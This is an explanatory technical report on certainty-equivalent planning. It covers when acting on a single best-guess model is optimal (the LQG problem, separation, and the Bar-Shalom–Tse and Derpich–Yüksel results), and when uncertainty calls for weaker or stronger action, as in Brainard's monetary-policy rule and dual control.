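# Planning with a Single Best-Guess World Model: Caution, Exploration and Irreversible Action

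## What it means to plan as if a model were certain

An agent that plans must predict what its actions will do. It usually has to learn this from data, which usually leave several possibilities open. Certainty-equivalent planning means choosing the action that would be best if the agent's best guess were exactly true. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, call it the simplest and most widely used policy for controlling partially observed systems. It is the best possible policy for some well-studied problems, but in others it makes an agent act too strongly, learn too little, or take an action it cannot undo.

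### Observing, updating, planning, acting

A warehouse robot, a chemical plant controller and a flight-booking program all repeat the same loop. The agent observes something, revises its beliefs about the world, makes a plan, acts, and observes again. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes this loop in the usual notation. At time *t* the world is in a state *s*, the agent receives an observation that may reveal only part of *s*, and it chooses an action *a*. The world then moves to a new state *s′* with probability p(*s′* | *s*, *a*). The agent has no direct access to these probabilities, only to its history of observations and actions.

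An agent's world model predicts what will happen, given the agent's situation and the action it takes. People use the term loosely, for video generators and learned simulators among other things, and Zhu defines it broadly too. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) defines it more narrowly, as any approximation of p(*s′* | *s*, *a*) whose error stays within a stated bound. The narrower definition is more useful here because a planner has to compare what would follow from different actions.

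Many agents have no explicit predictor and learn only a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions. The subject of this report may still apply to them. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent succeeds nearly as often as the best possible agent on a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an outside observer can recover the transition probabilities from its choices alone. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that randomize and to environments that agents see only in part. The theorem does not cover agents that care only about the next step.

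An agent can meet the theorem's conditions without having learned rare transitions, which are often the harmful ones. The proof also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so the theorem does not cover environments where damage can be permanent.

After some experience, the agent will still consider several models possible. Its posterior is the set of probabilities it assigns to them after seeing its data. To compute it with Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies each model's earlier probability by the probability that model gave to the new observation, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If two models start out equally probable, and one gave the observation a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, their posterior probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. A point estimate replaces this distribution with a single value or model. Zhu notes that it can be the posterior's mean (the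 average) or its mode (the most probable value), depending on the application.

### Noise and ignorance

The machine learning literature distinguishes *aleatoric* uncertainty, or noise, from *epistemic* uncertainty, or ignorance. The roll of a die known to be fair is uncertain because of noise, and practice rolls don't help predict it. If the die was drawn from a box containing some loaded ones, there is also ignorance about which die it is, and practice rolls reduce that a good deal. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, defines noise as the uncertainty that would remain for somebody with perfect knowledge of the true distribution, and ignorance as the lack of that knowledge. The line between them depends partly on how the situation is described, because an agent that measures an additional feature may find that some of what looked like noise was predictable.

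Noise is commonly distinguished from ignorance by saying that only ignorance goes away with data, which is right only if the data are of the right kind. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026), for instance, has ignorance vanish in the limit of infinite data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, uses a small example to show why the kind of data matters. A fair coin flip sets a hidden bit to 0 or 1. Observations at location A are further coin flips unrelated to the bit, while an observation at location B reveals the bit. A learner whose data all come from A is as ignorant about B after a million observations as after none, though a single observation at B would remove that ignorance. In a noisy variant where a small share η of the observations comes from B, the number of observations needed grows in proportion to 1/η.

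Young's point applies to prediction in general, but it matters most for agents, because an agent's own actions determine whether it ever visits B. An agent with no reason to visit B can collect data indefinitely and still be wrong.

Klenske and Hennig (2015) observe in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* that probability distributions describe noise within a model and uncertainty about the model equally well. This makes the two easy to confuse. A certainty-equivalent planner can account for all the noise in its one model, but it ignores the chance that the model is wrong.

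### The average model, the most probable model, and the average over models

A planner can turn a posterior over models into a plan in several ways. It can average the possible models into a single one and plan on that, or pick the most probable model and ignore the rest. It can also evaluate each candidate plan under every model and average the results, weighted by posterior probability. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, contrasts this last kind of averaging, which considers the expected return under several plausible models, with optimizing under a single one.

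The choice can reverse a decision. Suppose an agent has two models of some action. Under the benign model, which has probability 0.99, the action gains 1. Under the harmful model, with probability 0.01, it loses 1,000. Doing nothing gains and loses nothing. The average value of acting is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.99 − 10 = −9.01,

so a planner that averages over models declines. A planner that uses the most probable model sees a sure gain of 1 and accepts. Nor does it take fine tuning to produce the disagreement. The planner that averages will decline whenever the harmful model has a probability above 1 in 1,001. The planner on the most probable model accepts until that probability reaches one half. Throughout the range between, which is nearly all of the range where the question is interesting, it takes a bet that its own posterior condemns.

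This example depends on the 0.01 representing the agent's ignorance. If the agent knew that the action causes an accident once in a hundred tries, its single model would include that rate, and a planner using that model would also decline the action.

Planning on the average model happens to give the right answer here, because the unknown quantity is the payoff itself and the average payoff is just what the planner needs. In other problems the average model is the worst of the lot. Picture a robot that must pass through a doorway, and that gives probability 0.51 to the door being a metre to the left and 0.49 to its being a metre to the right. The average position is almost straight ahead, where both models place solid wall. A robot that plans on it will certainly crash. A robot that plans on the most probable model goes left and gets through about half the time, and averaging the value of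 each route over both models recommends the same turn. (Stopping to look would be better still.)

In control, "certainty equivalence" can mean planning on either the mean or the most probable value of the unknown parameters. Klenske and Hennig use the term for planning on the mean, while *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (2019) uses it for a controller that optimizes for the most likely system. The difference matters little there because the posterior is so often a normal distribution, whose mean and most probable value coincide. When the posterior is skewed or has two peaks, the two can differ, so it matters which one a planner uses.

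### A running example and three planners

The gamble and the doorway are one-off choices. To see how planning and learning affect each other one needs a problem that continues, and Klenske and Hennig supply about the simplest there is:

next state = *a*·*x* + *b*·*u* + noise.

Here *x* is the present state, *u* is the action, and the target is zero. Suppose a room has a new heating and cooling unit. The state *x* is the number of degrees by which the room is too warm or too cold, *a* is the share of that gap that remains after an hour if nobody touches the controls, *u* is the unit's setting, and *b* is the number of degrees that one notch of the setting adds. The cost is the square of the distance from the target, and Klenske and Hennig's version adds a penalty for the size of the action. The agent reads the temperature exactly and knows *a* but not *b*. Its posterior for *b* is a normal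 distribution with mean μ, which is its best guess, and variance σ², which measures how uncertain that guess is.

In this equation, the noise adds the same scatter to the next state whatever the agent does, while uncertainty about *b* is multiplied by *u*. A large action therefore turns a small uncertainty about the unit into a large uncertainty about the temperature.

The action also governs what the agent learns. If the noise has variance *Q*, then after one step the variance of the agent's belief about *b* falls from σ² to

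σ²*Q* / (*u*²σ² + *Q*).

If σ² and *Q* both equal 1, an action of size 3 cuts the variance to 0.1, and an action of size 1 cuts it to 0.5. An action of 0 leaves it at 1, because the agent learns nothing about the unit from an hour with it switched off. Control theorists say a problem has the dual effect when actions change both the state and how uncertain the agent will be later.

Three kinds of planner can use the same posterior for the same room in different ways. The certainty-equivalent planner replaces *b* with μ and chooses the setting that would be best if *b* were exactly μ. It may revise μ after every reading, but this learning is passive because the planner never chooses an action for the data it will produce. The cautious planner uses σ² as well as μ. It chooses the setting with the best expected result over all the values that *b* might have, but gives no weight to what it could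 learn from the setting. The dual planner counts both the direct results of an action and the value of the information it brings for later steps. When it departs from the action that looks best now in order to learn something useful, it is probing.

Moving from the certainty-equivalent to the cautious planner therefore corrects one fault and leaves another. The two corrections can even pull in opposite directions. In the gamble above, a cautious planner always declines. A dual planner that expects at least ten further chances at the same action would try it once, because the first try reveals which model is true, and on average the later gains then outweigh the risk. (This supposes that the agent can absorb a loss of 1,000 and carry on.)

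The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum introduced dual control in *Dual control theory. I* (1960), the first part of a series of four, where he posed the problem of designing an optimal controller with both aims. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, summarises Feldbaum's observation that the controller must direct the state towards the objective and, at the same time, probe the process it controls.

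Here, "reckless" and "cautious" compare an agent's action with the best use of the information it has. They don't describe its temperament or compare the action with what an all-knowing agent would have done. The planner that takes the gamble is therefore reckless, even though it will come out ahead 99 times in 100. An agent that weighs all its information properly and still fails was unlucky or had a bad posterior to begin with, which is a different fault. An agent can also be too cautious, as when it leaves the heating off for fear of what the heating might do and so never finds out.

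### How artificial agents come to plan on one model

When an agent ignores uncertainty about its model, the cause is usually that its training method does not record that uncertainty, rather than a deliberate choice by its designers. According to Zhu, the standard method is to collect observed transitions and adjust a network's parameters to give those transitions the highest possible probability. This is maximum likelihood estimation, and it produces a single setting of the parameters. If many other settings fit the data almost as well but disagree about situations the data do not cover, the trained network does not record that disagreement. The result is the most probable model under the posterior of an agent that began by treating every setting as equally plausible.

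Such a network can still represent noise by predicting a spread of outcomes instead of a single one, but that spread does not capture uncertainty about whether the model itself is right. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a network trained with the standard loss does not quantify the uncertainty in its predictions. The survey *World Models* (2026) adds that a single network tends to be overconfident on inputs unlike its training data, which is where a warning would be most useful for planning.

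A single network's predictions can still reflect some uncertainty. Zhu's derivation shows that a network trained on many environments, and predicting from the whole history of an interaction, approximates an average over the environments the agent might be in. Its predictions therefore reflect uncertainty about which of the familiar environments the agent is in, but not about whether training found the right parameters.

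Zhu writes that a common approach, once there is a model, is to treat it as an approximation to the true environment and optimize accordingly. The agent usually carries out only the first action of its plan, then plans again from the new observation. Replanning helps a great deal with errors that build up slowly, but it can't prevent damage that the first action causes immediately.

Agents built from language models can also end up planning as if they were certain, and this requires no training. They work in steps, and each step passes its result to the next as a search query, a filled-in form or a line of text. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that a near-tie between several options and a confident choice can produce exactly the same result. The next step then treats the decision as a premise, with no record of how uncertain it was. They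 call this confidence laundering, and in their tests a signal of the earlier uncertainty reduced overconfidence in later steps in every model they tried. A confidence score alone is only a partial remedy, though. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LProp* that a later step that has to revise an answer needs the alternatives, which a score does not contain.

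## When ignoring uncertainty costs little or nothing

In one class of problems, an agent loses nothing by planning on its best guess. Economists identified the class in the 1950s while studying how a policy maker should plan several periods ahead. Herbert Simon published the result in 1956 and coined the term "certainty equivalence". Theil (1957) proved a version of the result in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*. Under certain conditions, the best strategy begins with the action a planner would choose by setting every uncertain quantity to its mean. Later actions may differ from the original plan because the planner recalculates with new information.

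Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, set out the conditions under which a planner can ignore uncertainty without loss. The next state must be a linear function of the present state, the action and random noise, with coefficients the planner knows. The cost must be quadratic, growing with the square of the distance from a target. The noise must come from a known normal distribution, and it must be added to the state, not multiplied by anything the planner controls.

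### Why the variance drops out

The room with the new heating and cooling unit meets these conditions if the agent knows *b*, the effect of one notch of the setting, as well as *a*. Let *e* be the disturbance over the next hour, with mean *m* and variance *Q*. The agent wants the next gap, *ax* + *bu* + *e*, to have the smallest possible expected square. Writing *e* as *m* + (*e* − *m*) and expanding gives

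E[(*ax* + *bu* + *e*)²] = (*ax* + *bu* + *m*)² + 2(*ax* + *bu* + *m*)·E[*e* − *m*] + E[(*e* − *m*)²].

The middle term is zero because deviations from a mean average out to zero, and the last term, *Q*, does not contain *u*. The setting that minimizes the first term therefore minimizes the whole expression. That first term is the cost the agent would face if the disturbance were certain to equal *m*. Adding a charge for power, *ru*², does not change this conclusion, since the agent knows its own action.

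The argument also holds when the thermometer is imperfect. If the agent knows the present gap only as an estimate *x̂* with variance *V*, the expected cost becomes (*ax̂* + *bu* + *m*)² + *a*²*V* + *Q*. The added term, *a*²*V*, doesn't contain *u*, so it doesn't affect which *u* is best.

So noise raises the agent's expected cost but doesn't change how it should act. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty*, an online lecture with code, shows this for a one-variable problem by raising the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 3. The best controller corrects by about 0.52 per unit of deviation at every noise level, while the part of the expected cost that comes from noise rises from 0 to about 250.

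Whether ignoring uncertainty does harm can depend on whether the loss is squared. The online text *Certainty equivalence* (2024) has an example in which an agent must choose −1 or +1, and its loss is the distance from its choice to an unknown number. Suppose the number is −1 with probability 0.99 and 99 with probability 0.01. Its mean is 0, so a planner that uses only the mean rates the two choices equally. But the average loss is 1 for choosing −1 and 2.96 for choosing +1. If the loss were the squared distance, both choices would have an average loss of exactly 100, and the planner would be right to rate them equally. The text also proves that when the loss is a distance, the average loss under certainty equivalence is never more than three times the optimum, so the example is close to the worst case.

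Simon and Theil's planner is uncertain about disturbances but, as Hansen and Sargent stress, has no doubts about the model itself. The result covers noise and extends to ignorance of the present state, but not to ignorance of *a* and *b*.

Hansen and Sargent found that part of the result still holds under such doubts. Their planner wants decisions that hold up across a set of models near its own, so it prepares for the worst of them. It can still solve the problem as if the future were known and then insert forecasts, but the forecasts must come from a model it has deliberately skewed toward bad outcomes. In QuantEcon's example of a household with uncertain income, these pessimistic forecasts are enough to make the household save more. A planner that uses a single model can therefore be careful, provided that the model is more pessimistic than its best guess.

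### Many steps with a hidden state

When the agent plans over many steps, today's action might also affect how well it knows the temperature tomorrow. This can't happen in the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, where the dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic, the noise is Gaussian (normal), and the agent sees the state only through noisy linear measurements.

The agent tracks the temperature with a Kalman filter, the standard method for updating an estimate as measurements arrive. Let *V* be the variance of the estimate now and *R* the variance of the thermometer's errors. Over the next hour the variance grows to *a*²*V* + *Q*. The next reading then reduces it to

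(*a*²*V* + *Q*)*R* / (*a*²*V* + *Q* + *R*).

Neither expression contains the setting *u*. Because the agent knows *b* and *u*, it knows exactly how far its action has moved the temperature, and it moves its estimate by the same amount. With *a*, *V*, *Q* and *R* all equal to 1, the variance rises from 1 to 2 and then falls to 2/3, whether the unit is off or at full power. The agent could calculate before the first hour how uncertain it will be at every later hour. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives this as the reason the LQG problem has no dual effect.

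The rest of the proof works backwards from the final hour. Take the disturbances to have mean zero, and let the cost of each hour be *qx*² + *ru*². Suppose the agent has already shown that the lowest expected cost from the next hour onwards is *P*·E[*x*²] plus a constant that no action affects. This hour's problem is then the one-step problem again, and its solution is

*u* = −*K x̂*, where *K* = *abP* / (*r* + *b*²*P*).

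An agent with a perfect thermometer would use the same *K*. Acting on an estimate adds (*abP*)²/(*r* + *b*²*P*) times *V* to the expected cost. No action changes *V*, so this term is another constant, and the same argument applies to each earlier hour, back to the start.

In this problem the certainty-equivalent, cautious and dual planners all choose the same setting. The variance terms don't contain the action, so caution doesn't change the choice. Probing has no benefit because every action is equally informative.

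### Separation and certainty equivalence

The LQG solution has two properties that are easy to confuse. Separation means that an engineer can design the estimator and the controller separately, because the costs don't affect the filter and the noise levels don't affect *K*. Certainty equivalence means that the controller uses the estimate exactly as it would use the true state. The Stanford lecture notes *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control with Partial State Observation* use "separation principle" for both, which is harmless in LQG because both hold.

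With a different cost function, separation can hold while certainty equivalence fails. Suppose the room houses servers that fail above 30 degrees. The filter stays the same because it doesn't depend on the cost function. The best controller still needs only the estimate from the readings, so separation holds. But it keeps the room some way below 30, and further below if the thermometer is poor. A certainty-equivalent controller designed to save power would let the estimate sit just under 30, and an ordinary measurement error would then be enough to make the servers fail.

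*Separated design of encoder and controller for networked linear quadratic optimal control* (2014) covers systems in which the sensor's data must pass through an encoder and a communication link. In these systems, a certainty-equivalent control law can be optimal even when it may not be optimal to design the encoder and controller separately.

Certainty equivalence itself needs a careful definition. Van de Water and Willems (1981), in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*, show that "replace every random quantity by its mean" is ambiguous. Suppose a quantity is 0 or 4 with equal probability, so that its mean is 2. An engineer who describes the same quantity as the square of something that is 0 or 2 would replace that something by its mean, 1, and get 1 for the quantity. The system is the same, but the two "certain" versions of it differ. Their remedy is to find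 the best action for each way the uncertainty could turn out, and then average those actions using the probabilities given the observations. They prove that the discrete-time LQG problem is certainty equivalent in this sense. (In the doorway example, averaging the best actions still sends the robot into the wall. The definition is clear, but that doesn't make the policy good.)

### A theorem that was half right

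The backward argument worked because no action could change *V*. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974), in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, argued that this marks the exact boundary. Their theorem concerns linear systems with known coefficients and quadratic costs, but allows any kind of sensor, including nonlinear ones. It has two halves:

1. If past actions never affect the variances and covariances of the estimation error, certainty equivalence is optimal.
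2. If certainty equivalence is optimal for every choice of cost weights, past actions never affect those variances and covariances.

With the first half, Bar-Shalom and Tse extended certainty equivalence to problems where it was not previously known to hold. The second half would imply that wherever ignoring uncertainty is optimal, the agent's actions have no effect on what it learns. Nearly fifty years later, Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, found an error in the proof of the second half and showed that the claim is false.

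The proof splits the expected cost of an action into the ordinary control cost, which the certainty-equivalent action minimizes by construction, and the cost of future uncertainty. If the certainty-equivalent action also minimizes the sum, either the uncertainty cost doesn't depend on the action or it happens to be lowest at that same action. Bar-Shalom and Tse ruled out the coincidence by varying *r*, the penalty on acting. Changing *r* moves the certainty-equivalent action but doesn't change the uncertainty cost, so that action could not stay at the uncertainty cost's minimum for every *r*. But this argument fails when the estimate *x̂* is zero, because the action, −*K x̂*, is then zero for every *r* and the coincidence can still hold.

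Derpich and Yüksel built a three-step example in which the agent's actions affect what it learns, yet certainty equivalence is optimal because the best action for control is also the most informative one. The state starts from a normal distribution centred on zero, and the first reading carries no information, so the certainty-equivalent action is zero. The second reading reveals only whether the state is positive or negative, so it is most informative when both answers are equally likely. A first action of zero keeps them equally likely, while a large push would make the answer predictable and the reading nearly uninformative. If both coefficients are 1, the average variance left after the second reading is about 0.73 following an action of 0, and about 1.79 following an action of 3.

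Their second example doesn't rely on symmetry and looks more like an engineering problem. A sensor is exact as long as the state stays within some range and noisy outside it. The disturbances are bounded, and the best controller always keeps the state within the range. The 1974 condition fails because a violent enough action would push the state out of the range and make the readings noisy. Certainty equivalence is still optimal, because the best controller never takes such an action.

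Derpich and Yüksel's weaker condition follows from this. The 1974 definition requires that no sequence of actions affect the estimation error. They require this only within a set of policies that includes the optimal and certainty-equivalent ones. They also compare the error's average covariance rather than its covariance given each particular history of readings. They prove that this weaker condition is enough to make certainty equivalence optimal in the same class of problems.

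Their condition is sufficient, but they do not show that it is necessary. As Wang and colleagues noted in October 2026, we still lack a complete account of when certainty equivalence is optimal. To look for one, they reduced the problem to a single variable with no dynamics, keeping only the dual effect.

### When the model is learned

All of this assumes that the agent knows how its actions affect the system. Engineers more often estimate the coefficients from data and plan as if the estimates were correct. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) showed in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that if the estimates of the system's matrices are off by at most ε, and ε is small enough, the long-run average cost exceeds the optimum by at most a constant times ε², so halving ε cuts this bound to a quarter.

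A model error of size ε shifts the controller's gain *K* by an amount proportional to ε. The cost curve has zero slope at the best *K*, so a small shift raises the cost only in proportion to the square of the shift, and therefore to ε².

In the room example, ignoring uncertainty does little harm unless the estimate is far off. Suppose power is free and *a* = 1, so that the gap persists until somebody acts. The agent estimates the unit's effect as *b̂* and sets *u* = −*x*/*b̂*. If the true effect is (1 + δ) times the estimate, the next gap is −δ*x* plus noise, and the long-run average of the squared gap is *Q*/(1 − δ²), compared with an optimum of *Q*. An error of 10 per cent raises this average by 1 per cent, an error of 20 per cent raises it by about 4 per cent, and an error of 50 per cent raises it by a third. At 90 per cent, the average is more than five times the optimum. If the unit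 is twice as strong as the agent believes, each correction overshoots by as much as it was meant to remove, and the swings grow without limit.

No single number can therefore serve as "small enough" for every system. Mania and colleagues give an example with *a* = 1 in which the true effect of the action is tiny and the estimate is zero. The error is as small as one likes, but the estimated system has no stabilizing controller at all, so the method has nothing to compute. Their thresholds depend on the system. When the agent observes the state fully, the guarantee holds as long as the bound on the extra cost is smaller than the variance of the noise. For hidden states they require

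ε ≤ (1 − γ²)² / (τ⁴ Γ¹¹ *q*).

Here γ, which is below 1, bounds how quickly disturbances die away under the best controller and filter, and τ measures how much they can grow first. Γ is one plus the size of the largest matrix in the problem, and *q* is the size of the cost weights. For a fairly ordinary system with γ = 0.9, τ = 1, Γ = 3 and *q* = 1, the permitted error is about two ten-millionths. The proof requires an error this small. Many systems will tolerate far more, as the room does, but an engineer could rarely use the formula to certify a real controller.

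Mania and colleagues compare their result with a robust controller that Dean and colleagues designed to tolerate model errors. The robust controller's guaranteed extra cost shrinks only in proportion to ε, but the guarantee holds for much larger errors. Planning on the best guess therefore gives a lower cost when data is plentiful but is riskier when uncertainty is moderate. Dean and colleagues had already found this pattern in experiments. *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* presents a method intended to get both benefits by minimizing cost under the most likely model while requiring the controller to stabilize every model in a high-probability region.

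Mania and colleagues extend the result to agents that learn as they go by adding random noise to the agent's actions, with a variance that shrinks as 1/√*t*. All of the method's deliberate exploration comes from this noise rather than from certainty equivalence. The agent's regret, its total extra cost compared with the best controller, then grows roughly as √*T* over *T* steps, which is close to the best achievable rate. An earlier analysis using the robust controller had given *T*^(2/3).

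### Which conditions fail in practice

Realistic problems break the conditions in different places:

- **Uncertain effects of actions.** The agent doesn't know *b*, so a variance term now contains the action. As Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, point out, controlling a linear system with unknown parameters is really a nonlinear problem.
- **Observations that depend on actions.** Future uncertainty is no longer fixed in advance. Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations*, show that for one such class of sensors separation fails too.
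- **Losses that are not quadratic.** The expected cost no longer splits into the cost at the mean plus a variance that the action can't touch. The servers that fail above 30 degrees are a case of this.
- **Actions that cannot be undone.** The dynamics are not linear with fixed coefficients. In a controllable linear system, some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other, so the agent can always steer back after a mistake. A setting that burns out the heating unit makes *b* zero for good.

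## Acting too strongly when the effect of an action is uncertain

Suppose again that the agent in the room knows *a* but not *b*, the effect of one notch, for which its posterior has mean μ and variance σ². Let only the next hour count, and let the agent pay *Uu*² for power. Its expected cost is

E[(*ax* + *bu* + noise)²] + *Uu*² = (*ax* + μ*u*)² + σ²*u*² + *Uu*² + *Q*.

The noise variance *Q* again doesn't depend on the action, so it cannot affect the choice. The new term, σ²*u*², includes the action and has the same form as the charge for power, so an agent that is uncertain about its unit's effect should behave as though the charge had risen by σ².

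### The two actions compared

The cost is lowest where its slope is zero, which means μ(*ax* + μ*u*) + σ²*u* + *Uu* = 0. The cautious action is therefore

*u* = −*a*μ*x* / (μ² + σ² + *U*).

The certainty-equivalent planner treats *b* as exactly μ, which removes σ² and leaves

*u* = −*a*μ*x* / (μ² + *U*).

Klenske and Hennig trace the cautious rule to a 1964 paper by Dreyfus. The two formulas differ only in the σ² in the denominator, but that term can change the chosen action a great deal. Suppose the room is 10 degrees too warm, no heat leaks away (*a* = 1), power is free, and the agent's estimate of *b* has mean 0.5 and variance 1, ignoring the constant noise term. The certainty-equivalent planner treats each notch of cooling as lowering the temperature by exactly half a degree, so it chooses −20 to remove the whole gap. Its expected squared error is 0² + 1 × 20² = 400, compared with 100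 for an agent that does nothing. The cautious planner chooses −0.5 × 10 / 1.25 = −4, and its expected squared error is 8² + 1 × 4² = 80.

The 400 is easier to see with two equally likely values of *b*, 1.5 and −0.5, which have the same mean and variance as the bell curve. If *b* is 1.5, the 20 notches take the room from 10 degrees too warm to 20 degrees too cold. If *b* is −0.5, the unit heats the room instead of cooling it, and the room ends up 20 degrees too warm. The error is 20 degrees in both cases, and its square is 400. The plan would remove the gap only if *b* were 0.5. With 4 notches, the room ends up 4 degrees too warm if *b* is 1.5 and 12 degrees too warm if *b* is −0.5.

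In general, with *U* = 0 and *a* = 1 as before, the certainty-equivalent action is −*x*/μ, and its expected squared error is *x*²σ²/μ². Doing nothing gives a squared error of *x*². The certainty-equivalent action is therefore worse than doing nothing whenever σ² exceeds μ², meaning the estimated effect is smaller than its standard deviation. The cautious action has an expected squared error of *x*²σ²/(μ² + σ²), which is always lower than both. The table gives the expected squared errors as percentages of the error from doing nothing.

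| σ divided by μ | Certainty-equivalent action | Cautious action | Cautious action as a share of the certainty-equivalent one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 2 | 400 | 80 | 20% |

When the agent knows an action's effect to within a tenth, caution has almost no benefit. Acting too strongly is a problem early on, while data are scarce. Klenske and Hennig report that certainty-equivalent controllers often overshoot badly at the start and again after the system's parameters change.

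A penalty for acting makes the certainty-equivalent planner safer, even if that isn't the penalty's purpose. When the penalty *U* is above zero, the planner does worse than inaction only if σ² exceeds μ² + *U*. A designer could also make the planner choose the cautious action by adding σ² to the penalty, but someone would then have to know σ² and reduce the added amount as the agent learns.

### Brainard's rule for economic policy

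Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, reached the same result for a government or central bank that wants to hit an economic target and is unsure how strongly the economy will respond. Barlevy (2009), in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, sets out the model in a simple form. A central bank wants a variable *y*, say the gap between inflation and its target, to be zero. It observes a shock *x* and then sets an interest rate *r*, and the outcome is

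*y* = *x* − (*k* + ε)*r* + noise,

where *k* is the expected effect of the interest rate and ε is an error with mean zero and variance σ². If the bank minimizes the expected square of *y*, the best setting is

*r* = *x* / (*k* + σ²/*k*).

Multiplying top and bottom by *k* gives *kx*/(*k*² + σ²), which is the cautious action with *U* = 0. (The sign differs because Barlevy subtracts the effect of policy.) A bank certain that the effect of its policy was *k* would set *r* = *x*/*k* and cancel the shock, but an uncertain bank cancels only part of it. The uncertain bank misses its target on average in exchange for a less variable outcome, because the interest rate adds *r*²σ² to the variance and a smaller move adds less.

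Brainard concluded that this kind of uncertainty significantly changes the optimal policy, affecting how many instruments to use as well as how strongly to respond. A policy maker with one target should in general use every instrument available, whereas one is enough under certainty. If the room has a second unit that is as uncertain as the first, and their errors are unrelated, it is best to run each at about 3.3 notches of cooling. The expected squared error then falls from 80 to about 67 because the two units' errors partly cancel, which is also why investors spread their money over several shares.

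*Uncertainty and Simple Monetary Policy Rules* (1999), a Bank of England paper, later found the same pattern in a larger model, with five equations describing the British economy. Adding more noise to the economy did not change how strongly it was best to respond, as certainty equivalence predicts, but more uncertainty about the model's coefficients made a weaker response best.

Central bankers took this lesson seriously. Jefferson (2024), in *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking*, quotes Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, who wrote that "a little stodginess at the central bank is entirely appropriate" and that Brainard's result was never far from his mind at the Fed. Jefferson also sees Brainard's logic in the late 1990s, when Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chair, kept persuading colleagues to wait one more meeting before raising interest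 rates. That example fits Brainard's model less well, because his policy maker acts once and learns nothing, whereas part of the appeal of waiting must have been the data that would arrive in the meantime.

Barlevy complains that people cite Brainard's result as a general rule for coping with uncertainty, although Brainard was careful to say that it holds only for certain kinds of uncertainty.

### When uncertainty calls for a stronger action

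So far the agent has known *a*, the share of the gap that persists. Let it be uncertain about both coefficients. With the noise left out, the expected cost is now

E[*a*²]*x*² + 2*xu*·E[*ab*] + *u*²·E[*b*²] + *Uu*²,

and the best action is

*u* = −*x*·E[*ab*] / (μ² + σ² + *U*).

The numerator contains the mean of the product *ab*, which equals the product of the means plus the covariance of *a* and *b*. If the two are independent, the covariance is zero and Brainard's result stands. If they tend to be high together, the covariance is positive and can raise the numerator by more than σ² raises the denominator. With both means equal to 1, σ² = 0.1, a covariance of 0.3 and *U* = 0, the cautious action is 1.3/1.1, or about 1.18, for each degree of gap. The certainty-equivalent action is 1, so the planner that ignores uncertainty acts too weakly.

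Uncertainty about how well the room's walls are insulated could produce such a correlation. Good insulation would preserve both the existing heat and the cooling the unit supplies. The action would then work best when the gap would otherwise last, so a stronger action helps protect against a lasting gap. A negative covariance instead makes the cautious action even smaller.

The example requires a lot of uncertainty about *a*. Because no correlation can exceed 1, a covariance of 0.3 with σ² = 0.1 means that *a* must have a variance of at least 0.9, around a mean of 1. With *U* = 0 and both means positive, the cautious action is the larger one only if the correlation times the ratio of *a*'s standard deviation to its mean exceeds the same ratio for *b*. This never happens when an agent's estimates of its surroundings are proportionally more precise than its estimates of its own controls.

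Planning over several periods can produce the correlation even when *a* and *b* are independent. Two hours from now, the remaining part of today's gap is *a*²*x* and the remaining effect of today's action is *abu*, so both depend on *a*. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, makes the general point that Brainard's conclusion depends on independence, which fails in any model where shocks persist.

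The paper then simulates an economy hit by a single shock, with a thousand draws of the uncertain coefficients. In one run, the bank knows that half of any deviation persists but is unsure of the effect of policy, which has a mean of −0.5 and a variance of 0.25 (so σ² = μ², the break-even point in the one-step problem). The best policy is weaker than the one that ignores uncertainty. In the other run, the bank knows the effect of policy but is unsure of persistence, which has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, and the best policy is stronger than the one that ignores uncertainty.

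A small version of the second run shows why. The room is 10 degrees too warm, one notch adds exactly 1 degree, and the agent can run the unit for only one hour. It thinks *a* is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. The certainty-equivalent action is −5, which leaves the room 3 degrees too cold if *a* is 0.2 and 3 degrees too warm if *a* is 0.8. After that hour, the error shrinks by four fifths every hour if *a* is 0.2, but by only one fifth if *a* is 0.8. Summed from then on, the squared errors come to about 9 if *a* is 0.2 and 25 if it is 0.8. An action of about −6.4 overshoots more if *a* is 0.2, but that error soon disappears, and the average total falls from about 17 to about 14.

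The Australian simulation probably overstates the effect, because a normal distribution with those numbers gives about a one-in-six chance that persistence exceeds 1, in which case a deviation left alone grows forever. The paper also notes that a bank that discounts the future has less reason to act strongly, and that when most coefficients are uncertain at once, nobody can tell in advance which way the best response will move. The paper also assumes that the bank never learns the true coefficients. If the first error revealed them, the bank could correct it in the next period.

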